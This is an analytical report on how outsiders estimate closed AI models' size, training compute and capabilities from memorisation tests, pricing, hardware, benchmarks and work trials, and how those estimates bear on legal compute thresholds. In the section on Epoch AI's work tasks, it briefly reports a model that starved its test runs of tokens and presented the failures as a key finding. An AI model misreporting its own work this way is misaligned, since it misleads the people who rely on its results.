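| Single probabilities and delays (Ellis and colleagues) | Width, depth and parameters | 23% for width, about 65% for parameters | Too few samples, unfamiliar hardware |
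| Obscure facts (*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*) | Total parameters | Median of 1.48×, 90% band of 3.2× | Refusals, unusual training data, web search |
| Famous texts (Nikolić) | A lower bound on total parameters | Never too high on 16 models, but as low as 11% of the true size | Hidden reasoning, unusually heavy training on the classics |

Estimates of Claude Sonnet 4's size show how one method can expose an error in another. Its score on Li's questions gives a 90% band of 15 to 157 billion parameters. Nikolić's method puts it at 405 billion or more, because it clearly beat a dense model of that size at continuing famous texts. At least one estimate must be wrong. The 85% refusal rate is a good reason to suspect Li's, since refusing to name obscure researchers can lower a model's score on Li's questions but does not stop it from completing a line of *Hamlet*.

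The older gpt-3.5-turbo is the only model for which all three kinds of evidence are public. Finlayson and colleagues estimated its width at about 4,096, which would mean about 8 billion parameters in a dense network with 32 layers. Nikolić's formula gives 17 billion, with a lower bound of 9 billion. But Li reports a score of 62.2%, which corresponds to 245 billion on his line, with a band from 77 to 785 billion.

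A dense network of that width would need more than 1,100 layers to reach 245 billion parameters, while the open models that Ellis and colleagues tested had between 16 and 48. The three results can all be right only if gpt-3.5-turbo was a mixture of experts, which can hold many more parameters at the same width. Otherwise, Li's figure is more than ten times too high. The comparison is also uncertain because OpenAI served several versions under that name, and the three studies may have tested different ones.

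## Estimating training compute from price, speed, hardware and spending

Several AI laws use training compute to decide which models to regulate, so outsiders often want to estimate it. Training compute depends on a model's size and how much text it was trained on, and the leading companies keep both secret. An analyst can estimate a model's size from its speed and price instead of testing what it remembers. The analyst can also estimate compute without knowing the size, using the developer's chips or spending. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed enough to check a few such estimates.

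### What speed reveals about size

To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and for large models this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Suppose a company runs a model on eight Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can read up to 3.35 terabytes per second. Their combined maximum is 26.8 terabytes per second, but in practice they might reach 60% of that, or about 16.1 terabytes per second. If a customer receives 100 tokens per second, the chips can read at most 161 gigabytes for each token. At one byte per parameter, the model can use no more than 161 billion parameters per token.

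Each assumption in this calculation can change the answer.

| Assumption | Upper limit on parameters |
|---|---|
| As above | 161 billion |
| Two bytes per parameter | 80 billion |
| Half a byte per parameter | 322 billion |
| Sixteen chips instead of eight | 322 billion |
| Three tokens from each reading | 482 billion |
| Half a byte and three tokens from each reading | 965 billion |

Speculative decoding can get several tokens from one reading by having a small, fast model draft the next few tokens and the large model check them all in one pass. Other complications lower the limit. For example, the chips also have to read their stored record of the conversation, which takes some of the time.

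For a mixture of experts, the limit implied by speed may apply to total parameters rather than active ones. A company normally serves many customers at once, and their tokens use different experts, so the chips read most of the network on every pass.

The number and type of chips matter most, and outsiders rarely know either. In *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, Vladimir Nesov (2026), who posts estimates of model sizes on LessWrong, calculated the largest model that various machines could serve at 80 tokens a second. He assumed that parameters fill half the memory at half a byte each, and that speculative decoding triples the speed. Two servers with eight H100s each could hold 1.3 trillion parameters, while two racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips could hold 27 trillion. A customer who measured 80 tokens a second could therefore be using a model of either size.

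Some analysts guess a model's size from the hardware they expect its developer to use. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, another LessWrong post, suggested that Anthropic had designed Mythos for Google's latest chips. He guessed that it had 10 trillion total parameters, perhaps 800 billion of them active. He based these figures on what would suit the chips, without any measurements of Mythos.

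### Price and profit margin

A model's price gives another limit if the analyst knows how much of the price is profit. Processing one token takes about two operations for each active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If the chip costs $3 an hour and achieves 40% of that speed, a dollar buys about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations.

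Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.6. The next step requires Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after running costs. Tunguz, an investor and blogger, reports that the margin rose from −94% to between 40% and 50% by 2025. For 2026, he calculates a margin of 70% to 80% from revenue and cost per megawatt of data-centre power. The table applies figures from each period to the same $5 price.

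| Gross margin | Running cost per million tokens | Implied active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| −94% | $9.70 | 2.3 trillion |
| 45% | $2.75 | 660 billion |
| 75% | $1.25 | 300 billion |

The estimate varies almost eightfold depending on the margin alone. A company-wide margin is a poor guide to the margin on a single model, because it mixes subscriptions with API sales and large models with small ones. Customers also often pay less than the list price. For example, Anthropic charges a tenth as much for input it has recently processed and stored.

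Analysts can narrow the range by using speed and price together. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, used both to estimate the size of OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o produced 100 to 150 tokens a second and cost $10 per million output tokens, while the older GPT-4 Turbo produced at most about 55 tokens a second and cost $30. Erdil used an Epoch AI model of serving costs to compare GPT-4 with hypothetical smaller versions of it, and concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size. He assumed GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, which put GPT-4o at around 200 billion, but said this could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

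Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower, at about 60 tokens a second, and cost $15 per million output tokens. Erdil thought a very efficient service might just cover its costs running the original GPT-4 at that speed and price. He assumed that Anthropic made a good profit, so he concluded that Sonnet was considerably smaller than GPT-4 and guessed that it had 400 billion parameters. His guess also took into account that Sonnet kept most of its speed on prompts of 100,000 tokens.

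Neither company has confirmed these sizes. The 1.8 trillion figure for GPT-4 was a rumour, and any error in it carries over in full to the estimate for GPT-4o. Nikolić's test of famous texts gave GPT-4o a lower bound of 111 billion parameters, which is compatible with Erdil's figure but also with much larger ones.

### Fitting size to price

An analyst can avoid assuming a margin by looking at how price varies with size among models whose size is public. Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, used a database of about 276 models, updated in April 2026. The correlation between size and input price was 0.38 for models from 2024, 0.55 for 2025 and 0.80 for 2026. They fitted a separate curve for each year. The fits were moderate (R² between 0.45 and 0.58), and the estimates for closed models were very large.

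| Model | Input price per million tokens | Estimated parameters | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | 1.6 trillion | 0.2 to 12 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | 11 trillion | 3.5 to 38 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.00 | 17 trillion | 5 to 54 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | 46 trillion | 14 to 150 trillion |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | 74 trillion | 10 to 530 trillion |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | $21.00 | 145,000 trillion | 20,000 to 1,029,000 trillion |

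In their data, price rises more slowly than size, so estimating size from price magnifies every price difference. Their size estimates grow with roughly the square of the price for 2026 models and roughly the cube for late 2025 models. GPT-5.2 Pro cost 12 times as much as GPT-5.2, and they estimated it to be about 1,900 times as large. They estimated GPT-5.2 to be larger than the more expensive GPT-5.4 only because OpenAI released the two models in different calendar years.

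Premoli and colleagues reject the figure for GPT-5.2 Pro and say the method works only within the range of their data. That condition probably rules out most of the other estimates too. The largest open models in Li's later reference set had between 1 and 1.6 trillion parameters, and the estimate for every closed model that Premoli and colleagues list is above that range.

Profit margins are a likely reason for the inflated figures. Any company can sell access to an open model, so competition keeps the price near the running cost. Only Anthropic and its partners sell Claude, so its price can stay further above that cost. If a closed model is priced at three times what an open model of the same size would be, the 2026 curve gives an estimate nine times its actual size.

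### From size to training compute

The usual formula for training compute is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* the number of tokens in training. Predicting a token takes about two operations per active parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more. Meta trained its open model Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵. Meta reported the same figure.

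For a closed model, *D* is usually as secret as *N*. Analysts commonly assume that the developer used *r* tokens per parameter, which turns the formula into

*C* ≈ 6 × *r* × *N*²

Any error in the estimated number of active parameters is now squared in the compute estimate. If the parameter estimate is twice the true number, the compute estimate is four times the true value.

The value of *r* is also uncertain. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study suggested that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a given amount of compute. Nesov took 40 from Meta's work on Llama 3, tripled it to 120 for a mixture of experts that uses an eighth of its parameters at a time, and raised it to 240 for one that uses a thirtieth. For a model with a known number of active parameters, using 240 instead of 20 makes the compute estimate twelve times as large. Developers can also depart from the best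 ratio on purpose. Erdil notes that companies with many customers prefer to train a smaller model for longer because it costs less to run.

The amount of text that exists doesn't settle how much compute a training run used, because developers can train on the same text more than once. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, an online analysis of compute trends, the developers of Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout disclosed training sets of 36 and 40 trillion tokens. Training a model with 650 billion active parameters on 120 tokens per parameter would take 78 trillion tokens. A developer could reach that by training on 40 trillion tokens twice, since repeating text up to about five times does little harm.

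### Chips, time and money

An analyst who knows what hardware a developer used can estimate training compute without guessing the model's size. Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, the share of that speed they achieve (utilisation) and the length of the run. For a typical large model of 2025, Nesov assumed 100,000 H100s running for three months at 40% utilisation. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so the run would total about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. With 16-bit numbers, the chips perform half as many operations per second, so the same run would total about 3 × 10²⁶.

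To estimate the training compute of the largest model of 2026, probably Mythos 5, he began with electricity. He estimated that a leading AI company had 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2025 and used 300 megawatts for one training run. That would power about 200,000 H100s, which would perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in three months. Chips and power are fairly easy to estimate, because data centres are large and companies announce their contracts. The share of a company's computing that went into one run is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes estimates of how much computing each developer uses for research and for serving customers, but these are company-wide totals.

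Sometimes the only evidence of a model's training compute is what it cost to train. According to Willison (2025), Anthropic said in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model. Someone who knew only the cost could still have estimated the compute.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | $20 million | $50 million |
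| Price of one H100 for an hour | $4 | $2 |
| Speed actually achieved | 30%, 16-bit | 50%, 8-bit |
| Training compute | 5 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁵ |

The results differ by a factor of 17, but both are below 10²⁶. An imprecise estimate can be enough to tell whether a model is above or below a limit.

### Epoch AI's compute figures

Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI models with estimates of their training compute, and labels each estimate by how uncertain it is. "Confident" means Epoch expects the true figure to be within a factor of about three of the estimate, "likely" means within a factor of ten, and "speculative" means within a factor of about 30. A speculative estimate of 10²⁶ therefore covers a range from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷.

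An estimate also depends on what the analyst counts. In an essay with writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI explains that it counts both pretraining and later training, but leaves out work such as generating artificial training data. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, that work took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. When a smaller model learns from a larger model's outputs, Epoch also leaves out the compute used to train the larger one.

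When a developer discloses nothing useful about its hardware, data or costs, Epoch has sometimes estimated compute from benchmark scores, using models whose compute is known to work out how much a model with those scores would normally need. The estimate will be too high if the developer trains more efficiently than the developers of those models did. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly by a factor of ten or more. If it falls threefold a year, a score that took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would take 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and if it falls tenfold, 10²⁴. An analyst who applied the 2024 relationship to a 2026 model would therefore overestimate its compute by a factor of 9 to 100.

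Reinforcement learning causes the same kind of error even between models of about the same age. Epoch AI believes OpenAI made o1 by giving GPT-4o less than 10% more training, yet the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 48% to 77%. Anyone who assumed the gain came from pretraining would have greatly overestimated o1's compute.

### Anthropic's figure

Anthropic's disclosure of 4 December 2026 put most of that year's Claude models below 10²⁶ operations. Commenters in backslashN's thread added that, according to McCandlish, the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. Because the limit therefore covers the whole process, the outside estimates for pretraining alone look even less accurate.

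The table compares the limit with estimates for Claude models. The compute figures in the second and third rows are based on published estimates of total size, assuming that an eighth of the parameters are active and that Anthropic trained on 60 tokens per active parameter.

| Basis of the estimate | Model | Training compute | Compared with 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and price (Nesov) | Opus 4 series | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 times |
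| Price (Premoli and colleagues) | Opus 4.6 | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 120 times |
| Obscure facts (Li) | Opus 4.6 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | About a seventh |
| Hardware (Nesov) | Probably Mythos 5 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 13 times |

If Opus 4.6 is one of the models below the limit, the estimate from the price regression looks too high. Even the low end of its range, 14 trillion parameters, implies about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is over the limit. Li's estimate is well under the limit, but that is weak evidence for it because any smaller estimate would be too.

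Nesov had to guess which models Anthropic meant. In backslashN's thread, he said that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below 10²⁶ and Opus 5.0 possibly was too, but that Opus 5.5 had probably exceeded it, as Mythos and Fable may have. His figure for Mythos 5 may therefore still be right. His figure for the Opus 4 series may technically be right too, because the smaller Sonnet and Haiku models also count towards "most". But Anthropic said that some of the models below the limit had pushed the frontier of capability, which fits Opus better than Haiku.

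Nobody outside Anthropic can check the figure. The company had some reason to publicise it, since it makes its training look efficient. But publishing it also gave competitors useful information, and McCandlish used the figure to argue for stricter rules that would cover more of Anthropic's own models. The note about Claude 3.7 Sonnet had suggested something similar nearly two years earlier.

### Nesov's revision

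Nesov revised his estimate for the Opus 4 series within a day.

| Assumption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training compute | 3 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| Numbers used in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Chips used in training | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |
| Utilisation when serving customers | 60% to 70% | About 40% |

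The formula gives 6 × 120 × (650 billion)², or about 3.0 × 10²⁶, for the old assumptions and 6 × 60 × (450 billion)², or about 7.3 × 10²⁵, for the new ones. Halving the tokens per parameter lowers the estimate by a factor of two, and the smaller model size lowers it by another factor of 2.1.

The hardware figures had to fall by about the same amount. There are half as many chips, and each performs half as many operations per second because the numbers are 16-bit, so the total compute is a quarter of what it was. At 40% utilisation, 25,000 H100s would perform about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations at 16-bit precision in three months.

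Nesov then had to change his assumptions about serving customers, which Anthropic's figure did not cover. He had chosen the original model size partly because it agreed with reported profit margins at Anthropic's price. A smaller model costs less to run, so it should earn a higher margin at the same price. To keep the margin unchanged, he assumed that Anthropic's chips ran less efficiently than he had thought. If utilisation was 65% for a model with 650 billion active parameters, it would have to be 45% for one with 450 billion, which is close to the 40% he assumed.

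Other combinations would satisfy Anthropic's limit equally well. Nesov could have kept 650 billion parameters and reduced the tokens to 39 per parameter, or kept 120 tokens per parameter and reduced the size to 373 billion. He could also have left utilisation unchanged and accepted that Anthropic earned more on each token than reports suggested. The one disclosed number limited only the product of several unknowns, so he could not tell from it which of his original assumptions was wrong. His new estimate of 450 billion parameters is a compromise between them rather than a measurement.

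The revision also changed his estimates for models that the disclosure may not cover. He cut his forecast for the large model that Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January 2027 from 6 × 10²⁷ operations to about 1.5 × 10²⁷. The cut is reasonable if he was originally wrong about something common to all of Anthropic's training, such as the number format it uses. If the error was specific to Opus, the old forecast might have been better.

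Nesov suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI continue pretraining some older networks and release the results under new version numbers. Opus 5.0 may therefore have taken less compute than Opus 4.8. An analyst who assumes that compute rises with each version could rank the models incorrectly.

### Thresholds in law

California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced models, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶, some highly capable models are below California's threshold.

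IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, cites McCandlish as saying that reliance on the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, and he expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. He also wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Nesov's revised estimate would put the Opus 4 series at about seven times the lower threshold.

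Outside estimates are too imprecise to enforce either limit. Nesov's estimate for the Opus 4 series was above 10²⁶ before December, and the revised estimate is below it. A regulator who relied on either estimate could not have known whether the other was closer to the truth. The developer knows its own compute, so a regulator can require it to report the figure and audit the records afterwards. Epoch AI considers this one of the main advantages of compute thresholds.

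A law that sets a compute threshold must still define which compute counts. The EU's AI Act includes compute spent on generating artificial training data, while President Biden's executive order, now revoked, did not. If a model used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for ordinary training and a quarter of that amount to generate artificial data, its total would be about 1.1 × 10²⁶ under the EU's rule but below 10²⁶ under the order's.

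The problem is harder for international agreements, because a government may want to hide a training run. Under a proposal called Plan A, developers would share improvements in training methods while inspectors monitored every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN worried that if the strongest models need less compute than the plan's designers thought, smaller clusters would become dangerous and a secret project would be easier to hide. About 8,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ 16-bit operations in a year at 40% utilisation, and 800 could perform 10²⁵.

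Nesov replied that the danger depends on how much compute the most worrying capabilities require. He supposed that Fable 5.0 had needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods had cut the requirement to a third. A project using those methods would still need 10²⁶ operations to match Fable 5.0, and more to match Fable 5.2. His figure for Fable 5.0 is an outside estimate, so it offers only limited reassurance.

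Some researchers would rather limit a company's total research computing than the size of each training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, doubling the compute for experiments with the same amount of labour would speed up progress by about 37%, and a threshold for individual runs would miss this if no single run grew larger.

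Such a limit would need rules about which work counts. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes excluding some safety research and product development, but including doubtful cases so that companies could not escape the limit by relabelling their work. Outsiders can estimate a company's total computing from its chips and power supply more easily than they can estimate the computing used in one training run. They would need the company's own records to find out how much of the total goes into research.

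## Estimating what a closed model can do from test scores

An outsider who sees a closed model write a working program knows that it can write that program, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't. A different prompt, a tool for running code or a longer time limit might have produced a working program, so evaluators put much of their effort into getting test scores closer to the best the model can do.

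Successes need checking too. A model can pass by remembering a leaked answer, or because the grader accepted a bad one.

### From tasks to a prediction

To find out whether a model can do an accountant's work, an evaluator collects tasks from that work and sets some aside. The model attempts the rest with the tools an accountant would have. It uses these tools through a scaffold, software that runs the model's commands, returns the results and lets it continue until it finishes or runs out of budget. The evaluator grades the attempts, works out how far chance could have moved the score, and predicts the score on the tasks set aside. The model then attempts those tasks. A wrong prediction is useful because it shows that the first tasks were a poor guide to the work.

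The grading rule can change a model's score greatly. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark called AA-Briefcase from long office projects with thousands of scattered source files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the grading criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks. Suppose a task has 20 criteria and a model meets each one 85% of the time, independently. Its average score is 85%, but it meets all 20 on only about 4% of its attempts (0.85²⁰). The average is useful to an employer who has someone to fix the faults, but an employer who wants to hand the job over completely needs to know how often the model meets every criterion.

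### How far chance can move a score

If a model solves a task in 5% of its tries, a single try will probably miss the capability. The chance of at least one success is 40% in ten tries and 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) in 50. By the 3/*n* rule, ten failures in a row are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 30%.

A 5% success rate is more useful when the answers are easy to check. An attacker can run 50 versions of an exploit and see which one works, but a company that asks for a tax calculation may have no quick way to tell which of 50 answers is correct.

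Some benchmarks therefore measure reliability. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) cites an OpenAI result on AA-AnalystAgent, which asks questions about spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average score per attempt must therefore lie between 62.5%, if it never answered any of the other questions correctly, and 92.5%, if it answered each of them correctly four times out of five.

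A model's score also depends on which tasks happened to be chosen. If a model solves 65 of 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35/100), or 4.8 percentage points, and the 95% margin is about ±9 points. The model's success rate on all tasks of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 74%. Reducing the margin to ±2 points would take about 2,200 tasks. These margins are too narrow if many of the tasks resemble one another, as they do when an evaluator takes ten from each of ten projects.

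A comparison between two models can be more precise if both attempt the same tasks. Suppose model A solves 65 of 100 tasks and model B solves 57. If we treat the results as separate samples, the difference is 8 ± 13 points, which could easily be chance. But suppose we also know that both solved the same 55 tasks, A alone solved 10 and B alone solved 2. The uncertainty then comes only from the 12 tasks on which they differed, and the margin falls to about ±7. Outsiders can't make this calculation if a developer publishes only the two totals.

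### Merging scores into an index

Models often take different tests, and an easy test cannot separate two strong models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, described a way to put models and benchmarks on one scale, which Epoch AI uses for its Capabilities Index. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and the expected score is

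score = 1/(1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

When a model's capability equals a test's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. As capability increases, the score follows an S-shaped curve towards 100%, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises.

A small example has three models and two tests.

| | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | Not tested |
| Model B | 73% | 27% |
| Model C | Not tested | 50% |

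A and C have no test in common, but B has scores on both X and Y. Converting each score *p* to its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), simplifies the formula to α(*C* − *D*). The log-odds on test X are 0 for A and 1 for B, and on test Y they are −1 for B and 0 for C. B is therefore one step above A, and C is one step above B.

The scores do not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If A is set at 130 and C at 150, and the two tests have equal slopes, then B is at 140, the slope is 0.1, and the difficulty is 130 for test X and 150 for test Y. The fitted curves predict that C would score 88% on test X and that A would score 12% on test Y.

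These estimates assume that X and Y have equal slopes. If Y's slope is twice X's, the same four scores put B at 143.3, and the two predictions become 82% and 5%. Finding out which assumption is right would require testing more models on both X and Y.

Real scores never fit the curves exactly, so a computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the squared errors are as small as possible. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs, and left out models with three or fewer scores. They warn that the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Almost every model scores near zero on those, where the curve is flat, so it is hard to estimate where the curve will rise.

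Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows how much slopes differ between benchmarks. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Between 140 and 150 on the index, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Two models a few points apart on the index could therefore look almost equal on WeirdML but clearly different on ARC-AGI.

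### The Bayesian version

In November 2026 Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), this justifies the uncertainty estimates better and allows direct comparisons between models. The computer now draws thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, favouring sets that fit the observed scores well. A model's published index is its average over these draws, with an interval that contains 90% of them. If one model is ahead of another in 3,600 of 4,000 draws, the probability that it is more capable, by this measure, is 90%. Comparing the two intervals by eye is less reliable, because the models share many benchmarks and so their errors tend to move together.

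The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, and allows for less noise in scores near 0% and 100%. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included in the index.

A perfect score would imply infinite capability, because the curve never reaches 100%, so Epoch AI replaces perfect scores with 99.9%. Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the capability estimates. On ARC-AGI's curve, 99.9% corresponds to a capability of 178, compared with 167 for 99%. Including other benchmarks in the full calculation reduces the effect, but it falls mainly on the strongest models, whose ranking attracts the most interest.

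A model's index value can also change when the model has not. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at 166 that October. New scores for any model can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, and with it the estimated capability of every model that took the benchmark, so a quoted index value needs a date.

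### Predicting other tests

For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted curves explained 81% of the variation on average. This somewhat overstates how well the method predicts, because Ho and colleagues fitted the curves to the same scores. METR's time horizons provided a better test. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between the index and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models, then checked it on the rest and got an R² of 0.85. Predicting horizons from one benchmark at a time gave a median R² of 0.62.

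Their formula, on the paper's original scale, is

horizon in minutes = *e*^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65, which gives a predicted time horizon of about three hours. METR's estimate was 2 hours 17 minutes, so the prediction was too high by a factor of 1.3. Small errors in capability cause large errors in the prediction. A difference of 0.2 doubles the predicted horizon, and the ten best models at the time were within about 0.2 of each other.

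This prediction succeeds partly because the tasks are so similar. METR's tasks, like those in most benchmarks, have results that a computer can check, and many involve software. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts that use index scores to extend the horizons greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He relies on data from inside OpenAI and Google, where work is messier and the task horizon at 80% success has grown more slowly than such forecasts predicted. This is good evidence against treating a benchmark horizon as the length of task a model can complete in real work, though the two companies' tasks are also of a different kind from METR's.

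A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected from its index on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, which uses images. Some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering, so the software engineering scores were the better guide for someone choosing a model to write code.

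Adding more dimensions brings back the problem of identifiability. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) describes a version with four separate abilities and scores for human groups. Four of its ten runs converged to a second solution, in which the dates when models would overtake people shifted by months or years.

### Epoch AI's own work

In autumn 2026, Epoch AI tested models on its employees' regular work, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. People graded the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague's work. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average, and that the results for every task would have needed revision or been rejected.

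Automatic grading easily misses the kinds of mistakes the models made. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a crowded graph.

The researchers had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably. Removing it makes sense for finding what models still can't do, but it lowers the average. This is another reason not to read 65% as the share of Epoch's work that AI can do.

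The next round, on 17 November, compared newer models that had almost the same score on the index. Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%, but neither met the employee standard on any task.

A gap of 17 points would correspond to about 4 index points on a curve as steep as ARC-AGI's, and to about 11 on one as shallow as WeirdML's. Epoch AI finds that the best index score has been rising by 14 points a year, so the index did not capture a difference equal to between four and ten months of progress. The conversion is rough because a share of grading criteria is not the same as a share of questions answered.

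Part of the gap may be chance. The October round had 11 tasks. If the November round had about as many, and Fable's lead varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% margin of error on the average lead would be about ±13 points. Seventeen points would still be a real difference, but its size would be very uncertain.

Other tests of the same two models give different results. Zvi reports in *AI #195*, a weekly newsletter, that Astra is three points behind Fable on Artificial Analysis's index, and in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the lead disappears when Fable runs one reasoning setting below its maximum. Astra ranks first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call Astra bad at software engineering. OpenAI reports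 that Astra also leads on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional assignments.

| Test | Fable 5.2 against GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | About level |
| Artificial Analysis's index (Zvi) | Fable 3 points ahead at its maximum setting, level one setting lower |
| GDPx (Kan and colleagues) | Astra ranked first |
| Agents' Last Exam (IBTimes UK) | Astra 5.5 points ahead |
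| Epoch AI's work tasks (Hong) | Fable 17 points ahead |

The Agents' Last Exam leaderboard scored Astra on 122 tasks and Fable on 113, because it excluded nine of Fable's tasks that involved a fallback model. Even full marks on all nine would close a 5.5-point gap only if Fable scored below about 25% on the other 113.

The index is good for telling a strong model from a weak one, and the ten-point differences between generations usually show up across tasks. For choosing between two top models or predicting performance on a particular job, a few dozen tasks from that job are probably more useful than a more precise index score.

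The same models look much weaker on complete freelance projects. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, gives results from the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as a professional's. Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%.

### How much elicitation can add

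When the Remote Labor Index was released, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects. That rate rose sixfold in later tests, but those tests used both newer models and a stronger scaffold, so the improvement can't be credited to either alone. Running one of the old models in the new scaffold would have separated the two effects.

Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found that OpenAI had changed an older model's score on the page announcing GPT-6 Astra. The score of GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's version of the cybersecurity test ExploitBench went from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI explained that the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. More reasoning thus roughly doubled the same model's score, and no outsider could have reproduced the result.

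Tools and repeated attempts can add even more. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Palisade Research reached 95% on InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking exercises at about high-school level, using ordinary prompting, tools and several attempts at each exercise. Two earlier teams had reported 29% and 72%. Some of the improvement came from better models, but 29% was still far below what language models could do on these exercises that year.

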